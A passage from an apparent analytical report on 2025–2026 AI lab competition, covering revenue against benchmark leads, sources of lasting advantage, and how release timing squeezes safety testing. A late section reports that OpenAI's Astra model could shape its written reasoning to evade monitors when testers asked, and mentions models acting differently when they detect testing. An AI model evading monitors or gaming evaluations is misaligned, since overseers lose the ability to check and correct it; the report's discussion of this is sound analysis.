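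| Month | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI | First on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | OpenAI and Anthropic, tied |

Anthropic gained 20 points in the six months to April, while OpenAI had the leading model for all but 23 days. Anthropic gained only 1.3 points between July and October. Both labs' figures jumped between April and July, so part of that jump may come from a change in Ramp's data.

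Revenue followed a similar path. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose more than twelvefold between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, although the company never had the top-ranked model in that period. Growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter, when Anthropic had the top-ranked model on sale for only a few days, to 47% in the third, when it led for most of the quarter. The third-quarter increase was also smaller in dollars.

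This doesn't mean that leading the index hurt sales. Anthropic was short of computing power for much of the year, so its revenue depended partly on when new capacity became available. According to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, the company had usage limits on every plan in February and was turning customers away. The restricted Mythos Preview, which the ECI leaves out, can't explain the rise in customers, because the rise began months before the model's release.

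One likely reason is that the ECI covers many abilities, while customers spend mostly on coding. Programmers can prefer a model that trails on mathematics and general knowledge. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Claude already had 42% of the code-generation market in mid-2025, twice OpenAI's share, according to Menlo's survey.

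Anthropic's Opus models also trailed the frontier by only two to four months, close enough for buyers to choose on other grounds. Ramp judged in February that OpenAI's Codex was roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Code and cheaper, yet Anthropic won about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between the two labs. Differences in the products around the models probably explain some of that preference.

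OpenAI's revenue also grew without a top-scoring model. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't lead either index in July, but it cost much less than Fable 5. By August, OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35% in less than a quarter, to over $40 billion. The Financial Times article attributes this increase to the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI still trailed Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion. If businesses still provided about 80% of that, Anthropic earned around $13.6 billion from business customers.

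### When being first moves money

Having the leading model has sometimes brought in customers quickly. In 2024 Anthropic's share of the business market doubled from 12% to 24%, as some firms moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model, according to Menlo figures quoted by Willison (2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 1.2 ECI points ahead of the runner-up, GPT-4o, but 3.8 points ahead of GPT-4, which those firms were using. Customers compare a new model with the one they already use, so a model with a small lead over the runner-up can still be a big improvement for them.

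A model can also attract spending by making a new kind of work practical, even if it never tops an index. Opus 4.5 never led the ECI, but traffic from AI agents on OpenRouter tripled in the week after its release in November 2025. Menlo credits it as the first model that could carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, and one week of traffic can't prove that the model caused the increase. Still, the increase is consistent with the retention data, in which the customers who stay longest are in what Tunguz calls "foundational" groups. According to *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025), customers stay with the model that first solves their problem.

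Customers also pay for quality where mistakes are expensive. In June, Anthropic took at least 72% of Vercel's spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, compared with 61% overall.

For simpler work, a lead makes much less difference. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind the frontier when it came out in June, but it cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, and its daily traffic on Vercel rose about 50-fold in two weeks. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* show that by mid-November, more teams there used Jev than any other model, though its developer, TypeSafe AI, isn't one of the leading labs. More teams also still used Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had replaced in October, than Opus 5.5.

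The value of having the leading model depends heavily on a small group of buyers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from firms, and most of these are investor-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. Their engineering teams have the most use for a better model, but engineering spending has fallen from its summer peak. Between June and October, customer support grew from 0.8% to 13.3% of the spending Ramp could classify, and Kharazian expects it to rely on cheaper and faster models.

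## Choosing an advantage that outlasts a model

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business revenue while OpenAI's models held the top scores, so a lab can have an advantage that doesn't depend on its latest model. The labs are betting on different advantages. Anthropic has built its business on a coding tool and plans to automate its own research. Google has its own chips and billions of existing users, OpenAI has ChatGPT, and several others compete on price or give away their models' weights.

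### Products built around the model

A model on its own only returns text. Claude Code, which Anthropic made generally available in May 2025, surrounds the model with software, called a harness, that finds the relevant files, passes them to the model, runs the code the model writes and feeds back any errors for another attempt. A company that adopts Claude Code sets permissions, connects it to the systems that test and publish its software, and gets its engineers used to it. If a rival then releases a slightly better model, the company would have to redo much of that work to switch, so it has a reason to wait for Anthropic's next model.

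PitchBook made this case to investors in June 2026, arguing that switching costs remain after benchmark leads fade. It put Claude Code's share of corporate coding at 54%. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, reports that Claude Code's annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June. This growth supports PitchBook's argument because OpenAI had the top model on the ECI for nearly all of that time.

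OpenAI's Codex is the best evidence against this. It came out in April 2025 and had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026. 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) attributes the slow start to OpenAI's decision to treat Codex as a research project, with poor Windows support and few resources. In February OpenAI released a stronger coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, and a desktop app for running several agents at once. In April it added the ability to operate a computer. Codex had 5 million weekly users by June 3 and 20 million by late August.

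The last figure probably overstates how many people code with Codex. In July OpenAI merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that the 8 million users OpenAI announced that month included both products, and the August figure may do so too. A separate estimate from the data firm TickerTrends puts growth in the four weeks to August 10 at 20.8% for Codex and 5.2% for Claude Code. Claude Code's growth had slowed, but at 5.2% every four weeks it would still almost double in a year.

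Judging by Codex, a well-funded rival can build a comparable product in about half a year once it makes the product a priority, provided it also has a comparable model. At release, GPT-5.3 Codex roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and the July surge began within days of GPT-5.6's release. Anthropic responded within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users by extending a promotional price on Fable 5 and raising Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%.

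Anthropic's advantage is also narrow. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that business users of Claude who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Anthropic is trying to change this with Cowork, which applies the methods of Claude Code to other office work. Until Cowork succeeds, the company will depend heavily on one kind of customer, as PitchBook also warned.

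### Google's users and chips

Google can offer a new model to people who already use its search engine, phones and office software. It also designs its own AI chips, so it pays less for computing power than a lab that has to cover a chip designer's profit. Its other businesses can fund research while its models are behind.

Google had that last advantage in 2026. It was more than seven months behind the frontier in early October, and six weeks behind after it released Gemini 4 Argon. A start-up seven months behind might have struggled to raise money for its next model, but Google could keep spending. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had warned that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting" because Google planned to raise another $80 billion for AI.

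The evidence that distribution wins users is weaker. Axios reported that Gemini took consumer market share from OpenAI in the fall of 2025. But Gemini was outperforming OpenAI's models then, so people may have switched for the better model. A fairer test would be whether Google kept those users during its weak months in 2026. Data on business spending can't show this, because they mostly leave out firms that get Gemini with their office software.

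Google fell behind Moonshot and Z.AI even though it had its chips and users throughout. These assets gave it time to recover but didn't improve its models. Google has also leased about $161 billion worth of its chips to Anthropic, a competitor, which protects Google's income if Anthropic wins but makes that more likely.

### Consumer habit

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, before any comparable product from the other leading labs, and for many people it is still the assistant they think of first. Few of these people compare benchmark scores. The longer they use ChatGPT, the more of their past conversations and preferences it stores, which makes switching to another assistant less attractive.

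This habit has lasted longer than any model's lead, but it is weakening. OpenAI has lost users to Google. It also missed its internal targets for users and revenue in early 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. The habit is also expensive to maintain, because serving free users takes up much of OpenAI's computing power.

OpenAI now uses ChatGPT to sell agents to people at work. About a fifth of Codex users in June were not developers. OpenAI's annualized revenue from businesses grew by about 50% between the start of the quarter and late August, compared with 35% for the whole company. It is hard to tell how much of this growth came from ChatGPT's popularity, because OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT app the day it released GPT-5.6. Customers may mainly have wanted the new model, which was also cheap.

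### Low prices

A lab that can't offer the best model can offer a good one for less. Meta's Muse Ember, released by November 9, scores 36 on the Artificial Analysis index, eight points below Meta's larger Muse Wonder, but costs about a fiftieth as much per task. Artificial Analysis also found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon performs about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task.

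The trouble is that everyone's prices are falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, of October 8, reports research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, who found that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 47% a quarter over the past three years. This is a 13-fold drop each year, slower than the 50-fold median in Epoch's 2025 study but still very fast. The time for the cost to halve is

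3 months × ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.47) ≈ 3.3 months

A lab that charges half as much as its rivals is about 14 weeks ahead of them on price, which is roughly the length of a long stay in first place.

The expensive labs also lower their customers' costs. Anthropic, which rarely competes on price, says in its filing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, released 60 days earlier. The industry trend would have produced a fall of about 34% in that time.

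A lab can keep its prices low for longer if its costs are low. Google's may be, because it makes its own chips. Meta can afford to sell Ember at little or no profit because most of its income comes from advertising. A lab that depends on model sales can't do that for long.

### Open weights

A lab that publishes its weights gives up much of the income from running the model, because any company with enough chips can sell access to it. In return, the lab gets users it could not have served itself, and outside developers improve its model. It also hurts closed labs by giving their customers a cheap alternative. Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek rely on this strategy.

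It has worked very well for adoption. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's service for developers was handling at the end of March. But open models sold for an average of only 13 cents per million tokens in Menlo Ventures' data. At that price, Fireworks' traffic would bring in about $1.9 billion a year, which would go first to Fireworks.

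The labs themselves earn little. The table gives annualized revenue as reported in October by Stewart.

| Company | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.AI | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek together earn less than 4% as much as Anthropic and OpenAI. They can also lose their popularity quickly. Between January and July 2026, the best open-weight models on the ECI led for 70, 13, 57 and 30 days before another open model passed them. A Fireworks customer can switch to the new leader without changing supplier.

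Open weights make more sense for a company that earns its money from something other than its models. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Amazon rents out computers, so it can profit when customers run Ergo on them. It can also profit when customers choose a competitor's model, because its cloud service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

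Whether Ergo saves money depends on what its failures cost. Suppose Opus 5.5 costs $1 per task and Ergo costs 10 cents. Over 100 tasks, Ergo saves $90 but fails 20 more times. Ergo is cheaper overall only if finding and repairing each extra failure costs less than $4.50, the price of a few minutes of an engineer's time. That may be realistic for sorting customer emails, but it isn't for changing a bank's payment software.

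### Exclusive access to computing power

When chips are scarce, a lab that has reserved them can train and sell models while its competitors turn customers away. Demand can rise suddenly. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours. More efficient software gave OpenAI only about 10% more capacity per subscriber, so the rest of the capacity it needed had to come from chips.

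Anthropic has made the largest commitments relative to its size, but little of the computing capacity is strictly exclusive to it. Kahn reports that it has promised cloud providers at least $475 billion, including $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. At least three of those four release their own models, so they compete with Anthropic and can use its payments to improve those models.

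Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX shows the risk of relying on rented chips. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for a data center with more than 220,000 chips. The contract runs to May 2029, but according to PitchBook, either side can end it on 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or about three months' rent. The company could probably afford that, but it might not find that many spare chips elsewhere in three months.

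Anthropic is trying to depend less on other companies' chips. In June it was in talks for Samsung to make a custom chip, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Even a successful chip would take years to match what Google has built, and Anthropic would still need factories, memory and electricity that other companies also want.

Reserving chips has done more to protect sales than to protect a lead in model quality. Anthropic lost customers in February because it lacked the capacity to serve them, but the leading Chinese labs have kept up with Google and Meta with access to far fewer chips. If the shortage ended, the reserved chips would become a burden, because Anthropic would be paying for capacity that anyone could rent cheaply.

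### Automating research

Anthropic's most ambitious plan is to have Claude develop its own successors. Mowshowitz reads the company's share filing as making this the core of the business, under the name "closing the loop". Anthropic uses that phrase for a future stage when agents can build and train models themselves, and accepts that this stage may never come.

Such an advantage is commercially attractive because it could compound. A better model does research faster, which produces an even better model sooner. A company with enough money can copy every other advantage in this section, but a lab that improves twice as fast as its rivals would pull further ahead every month.

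How far a leader pulls ahead by speeding up its work depends on how soon its rivals get the same tools. Suppose a leader doubles its pace from 14 ECI points a year to 28, and a follower does the same six months later. In those six months the leader gains 14 points and the follower seven, so the lead grows by seven points and then stops growing. At the new pace, seven points are worth three months. A single speed-up therefore extends the lead by a useful but limited amount, and to keep pulling ahead the leader has to keep finding new speed-ups before its rivals do.

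Anthropic can show real progress. According to 雷峰网's *别再盯着 800 亿美元亏损了，Anthropic 的 AI 造 AI 已推进到 26%！*, a Chinese-language account of the filing, Claude contributed more than 90% of the company's code in September. Claude led 26% of research in August, meaning that it did most of the work from a broad goal while a person supervised. No task that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Some of the experiments are more informative than these percentages. Anthropic asked successive models to speed up the same piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. In another test, nine agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed about 97% of a predefined performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a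 week. In both cases people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and choosing these well is a large part of research.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR's October assessment estimated that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it used to make in two, and that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The estimate is very uncertain, and readers can't check the redacted evidence behind it. Anthropic also commissioned the assessment, and invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, points out that a company about to sell shares has an interest in showing acceleration.

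Even if METR is right, Anthropic needs to be faster than its competitors. Whether it is faster is much less clear, because Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to have sped up. Anthropic's best public model went from 150 points on the ECI in November 2025 to 174 a year later. OpenAI also had a model at 150 points in the fall of 2025, and by November 17 its GPT-6.2 Astra was tied with or directly behind Fable 5.2.

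Rivals are also pursuing self-improving AI. The Information reports that OpenAI sponsored a conference on it, and that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised $650 million for it. Anthropic sells Claude, the tool it relies on, so competitors can use it for their own research, as Meta reportedly does on a large scale. Anthropic keeps an advantage only to the extent that its internal models are better than the ones it sells, or that it has learned to use Claude better than its competitors have.

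### What Meta's money bought

Meta is the clearest case of a lab that tried to regain its position by spending money. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B was only one point behind the top model on the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nine months later, Llama 4 Maverick came out 11.6 points behind the frontier, and Cloutier and colleagues describe it as ending the momentum that DeepSeek R1 had given to open models.

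Meta responded in the summer of 2025 by paying about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, putting Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory and recruiting researchers from its main competitors. In April 2026 it released the first Muse model, which was six points behind the frontier. Meta's best score had risen by almost 20 points in a year, compared with about 14 for the frontier, and Meta had recovered roughly half of the ground it had lost since 2024.

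Meta then stopped catching up. Its Muse Spark 1.2 was 7.3 points behind in August. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 and Fable 5.2 at 65, a gap of 21 points, although Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

In less than a year, Meta's spending put it among the labs about six months behind the leaders, but gave it no advantage over the others in that group. Moonshot, with annualized revenue of about $1 billion, released Kimi K3 three weeks before Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and Kimi K3 scored higher. This suggests that a lab can join that group for far less than Meta spent, and that money alone isn't enough to catch the leaders.

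Meta may still think the money was well spent. It can use Muse in its advertising and social media products, where a small improvement reaches billions of users. Benchmarks don't measure that return. But if its own models met all its needs, Meta would have little reason to spend billions of dollars a year on Claude.

### Are models becoming interchangeable?

When buyers see no important difference between sellers' goods, as with wheat or steel, they choose on price, and sellers usually earn thin margins. If AI models are becoming interchangeable in this way, most of the advantages above will matter more than the models, and the labs' valuations will be hard to justify.

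Those who expect this have a strong case. Open models match a record in months, and the cost of a given ability halves about every 14 weeks. Most large companies already use several model families, and most can leave a lab at short notice. Each task needs only a certain level of ability, so the argument holds even if followers never reach the frontier. Once several models reach the level a task needs, a better model is worth nothing extra for that task, and this will be true of more tasks as models improve. In July and August, many buyers decided that Fable 5 was better than they needed and chose something cheaper.

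The opposing case rests on what customers pay. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 90% of the revenue of the eight companies in the table above. Anthropic's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026, which no seller of an interchangeable good could normally keep. SemiAnalysis sees Anthropic as the clear winner among businesses and expects it to invest its profits in better models, which would extend the lead. On this view, each new generation of models can do harder work that customers pay a premium for, and by the time followers catch up, customers are paying that premium for the next generation.

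Both sides are right about part of the market. Customers already choose models by price for classifying emails or summarizing documents, but not for long coding projects. The two sides disagree about which part will grow faster.

Revenue concentration is weaker evidence than it looks, because computing power is scarce, and in a shortage even sellers of identical goods can charge high prices. Anthropic's margin could come from having a better model or from having chips when others had none, and its accounts so far don't show which. Short lags are also weak evidence, since Kimi K3 was four months behind on the ECI but did much worse than the leaders on long attacks against computer networks.

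The most useful evidence on whether models are interchangeable would be the labs' gross margins after the chip shortage ends. If models are interchangeable, margins should fall sharply. Otherwise, the best labs should keep most of theirs.

A second test is what happens to a model's price and sales when an equally good rival appears. Anthropic extended a discount within hours in July, which fits the first view. But it lost only about 5% of its revenue to price cuts and discounts in the third quarter, which fits the second.

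Open models' share of spending is better evidence of whether models are interchangeable than their share of tokens. That share of spending rose sharply on Vercel's gateway over the summer but fell in Menlo's survey. If large companies start to spend a larger share on open models, as Vercel's developers did, the case that models are interchangeable will be much stronger.

Finally, the labs could publish how much each year's new customers spend in later years. PitchBook estimated in June that Anthropic's existing customers were spending 40% more than a year earlier. If existing customers still spent much more than they did a year earlier after growth slows, that would mean they stay by choice. For now the spending data favor the view that the best models are still distinct products, but the market has had a shortage throughout its history so far.

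### How long the advantages have lasted

The durations below run to December 5, 2026.

| Advantage | Main example | How long it has lasted | What would erode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product built around the model | Claude Code | 19 months, with Codex a serious rival since about July 2026 | A rival tool with an equal model, or easier ways to move between tools |
| Existing users and own chips | Google | Since before ChatGPT | Another long period with weak models, or cheap chips for everyone |
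| Consumer habit | ChatGPT | Four years, weaker since fall 2025 | Assistants built into phones and office software |
| Low price | Gemini 4 Neon | 17 days | About 14 weeks of normal price declines |
| Open weights | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI | Almost two years as a strategy, 13 to 70 days for a single model | A better open model, or hosts that keep most of the revenue |
| Reserved computing power | Anthropic | Since at least early 2026 | The end of the chip shortage, or a supplier that cancels |
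| Automated research | Anthropic | About a year of faster progress, with no clear gain on OpenAI | Rivals that automate equally well, or limits on what AI can do without people |

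## Deciding when to release a model and how long to test it

A lab usually has a model for weeks or months before releasing it, and it can choose how long to wait. Waiting longer gives the lab more time to test the model and fix problems, but a rival may release an equally good one in the meantime.

### Four dates for the start of a lead

A lead can start when a lab finishes training a model, when its staff begin to use it, when selected outsiders get access, or when anyone can buy it. The choice of starting point matters a great deal for two 2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

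Mythos Preview looked unusually capable during training, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it widely. Anthropic's system card dates the start of internal use to February 24. On April 7 the company gave roughly 50 organizations access to find and fix security flaws in important software. About 150 more were due to join from June 2, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The public version, Fable 5, went on sale a week later.

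OpenAI hasn't said when its staff started using Astra. Willison guesses late July, because spending on AI agents by OpenAI's researchers began to climb steeply then. On September 3 OpenAI opened Astra to a limited number of organizations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two days later Sottiaux, the head of Codex, wrote about the period before general release in the past tense, so the restricted stage was probably very short.

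| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | mid-February (assumed) | unknown | unknown |
| Internal use | February 24 | late July (a guess) | about 150 days |
| Restricted release | April 7 | September 3 | 149 days |
| General release | June 9 | September 3 to 5 | 86 to 88 days |

Anthropic was five months ahead by the internal and restricted dates, but three months ahead by the date customers saw. Counting from the end of Anthropic's training to Astra's release gives 200 days, which overstates the lead because it compares different stages.

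The general relationship is

public lead = internal lead − (leader's wait − follower's wait)

where each wait runs from internal use to general release. Anthropic waited 105 days and OpenAI about 40, so an internal lead of 150 days became a public lead of about 85. Every week that a leader waits costs it a week of public lead, unless its rival also waits a week longer.

In these figures, Astra is the model with which OpenAI caught up. But GPT-5.5 Pro had scored within a point of Fable 5 on the ECI by April 23, almost seven weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. If that counts as a match, Anthropic had no public lead in general ability, although Mythos Preview was well ahead in cybersecurity.

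Cloutier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was released 218 days after training ended and Mythos 114 days after, but these figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI used part of the 218 days to turn GPT-4 from a base model into an assistant, so not all of that time went to testing. For Mythos, Cloutier and colleagues assume that training ended in mid-February, but Anthropic's system card describes the version that staff received on February 24 as an early one, which suggests that training continued. If Anthropic finished a month later than assumed, the delay was about 85 days. More than half of the 114 days also came after the restricted release, when outside organizations were already using the model.

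### What a lab gains and loses by waiting

Delaying a model's release loses sales, but the loss can be smaller than the revenue the model would have brought in. Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what businesses in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's models in July. If that share applied to all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, Fable 5 would have brought in about $650 million a month. Most of those customers would probably have bought a cheaper Claude model if Fable 5 had not been available, so a month's delay would have cost Anthropic much less than that.

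Anthropic was also short of computing power in the spring. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. A lab that can't serve its existing customers loses little by keeping its most expensive model off the market for a while.

Reputation can favor releasing early or holding back. A lab that releases first gets the top score and the headlines, but also the blame if criminals use the model. A restricted release can be good publicity too. Anthropic said on April 7 that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, which is a stronger claim than most product launches make. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to try new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk, before putting them on a model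 like Mythos. Axios noted that Anthropic went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. A skeptic could conclude that the model was never that dangerous, but the planned work on safeguards is another possible explanation.

Restricting access makes a model harder to copy, since a rival can't easily collect millions of answers from a model it can't buy access to. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked some requests that looked like distillation and passed them to the older Opus 4.8, according to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model*. But restricting access to Mythos Preview never kept it completely secret. Google was one of the first organizations with access, under terms that limited its use of the model to cybersecurity, and every other lab could see from Anthropic's published scores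 what was possible.

The risk of misuse is the best argument for delaying a release, at least for models that are good at hacking. A model that finds flaws helps attackers and defenders equally, but defenders need time to write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and the first partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in eight weeks. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

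Defenders' head start is useful only until someone else offers the same ability without restrictions. In October the best open-weight model was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so defenders had at least six months. They would have had less time if an open-weight lab had been closer behind. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find before the head start ends.

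A lab can also keep using a model that it doesn't sell. In the post that Liberty quotes, Sottiaux called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. A lab that waits gives up some sales but still benefits from using the model in its own research and products. Selling the model gives competitors the same benefit. For a lab that expects its models to speed up its research a lot, holding back the best one for longer than safety requires could even be the most profitable choice.

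### OpenAI's release under pressure in 2025

Google's Gemini 3 took first place on the ECI from OpenAI on November 18, 2025. On December 1 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Fortune (2025) reported that he moved resources to improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, and a version of it put the company back in first place.

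OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in response to the code red, because nobody trains and tests a model like that in ten days. Altman had also reportedly told staff that the next model was already ahead of Gemini 3 in internal tests. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

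The pressure may still have changed the date. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* carries a news report in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI had moved the launch forward from later in December. Both dates were in December, so the change saved at most 20 days. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* adds that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release so they could improve the model.

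The two reports suggest that a rival's model can move a release by one to three weeks, which would matter a lot if that time were cut from a month of testing. Neither report claims that OpenAI dropped a safety test.

OpenAI also seems to have overestimated the danger. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that the damage was smaller than Altman had feared. That fits the spending data, which show that customers rarely leave a lab for losing first place for a few weeks. The code red was also less exceptional than its name suggests. OpenAI had declared others before to make staff drop lower-priority work and focus on one goal, its research chief Mark Chen told Bloomberg in *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

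### How much testing fits into a short lead

The typical leading model has stayed in first place for 48 days. A lab that spends six more weeks testing such a model may release it just as a rival overtakes it. Short leads therefore push labs to test faster, to test before training ends, or to leave some testing until after release.

Public evidence on testing time is thin. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is partly convincing, because a lab can run automated tests in parallel. Suppose it wants to be 95% sure that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. It needs about 30,000 tasks without a single failure:

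tasks needed ≈ 3 / highest acceptable failure rate

With enough computers, a lab can run its test tasks in a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the results predict how a model will behave in real use only if the tasks resemble that use and the model behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested.

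Tests that rely on people are much harder to speed up. To find out whether Mythos Preview could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic asked experts to question it over many steps and had biologists with doctorates use it to plan attack scenarios. These trials took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of the model that lacked safeguards, then used automated tests to argue that the final version had comparable abilities. This is a reasonable shortcut, but the slowest and most realistic tests were not run on the version that partners received.

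Anthropic also acknowledged that Mythos Preview scored close to full marks on many of the company's clearest tests, which left Anthropic relying more on staff opinions and noisy trends. Late in the process, the company found oversights that could have made it underestimate the model. More time would have helped with the oversights, but the high scores call for new tests, which take much longer to design than to run.

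OpenAI's schedule for Astra was tighter. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in the model. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement, having confirmed the rating, tightened security and extended its monitoring of the model. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%.

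Some testing continued right up to the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before launch, described a new round of simulated attacks on the safeguards as still in progress. Six days after launch, the company revised the system card to add that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable.

The safeguards also rely partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra while still investigating this, arguing that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules. That may be true, but the monitors offered weaker protection than before.

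Four weeks was evidently enough time to build better filters and stricter security, but not to solve the monitoring problem. A few more weeks might not have solved it either.

### When a rival relaxes its safeguards

The leading labs have written policies on which safeguards a dangerous model needs, and some of these policies depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework, mainly to cover training and internal use better.

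Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones, because doing so would add little to the total risk. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic hasn't promised to carry out the second group alone, so it no longer needs an exception for those measures.

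The argument for such clauses is that a careful lab achieves little by withdrawing from the market if its customers move to a careless one. But if every lab has a clause like this, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. The lab using the clause also decides whether its condition is met, at a time when it is losing customers. OpenAI's promise to announce any change is therefore the most useful part of its clause, since outsiders can at least object.

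Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though, according to its system card, its policy did not require it to. OpenAI added safeguards to Astra because its framework required them. The exception clauses decided neither case, but both labs were at or near the front at the time, and a lab that is behind has more reason to use an exception.

### The race as a mathematical model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out what competition does to safety in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest

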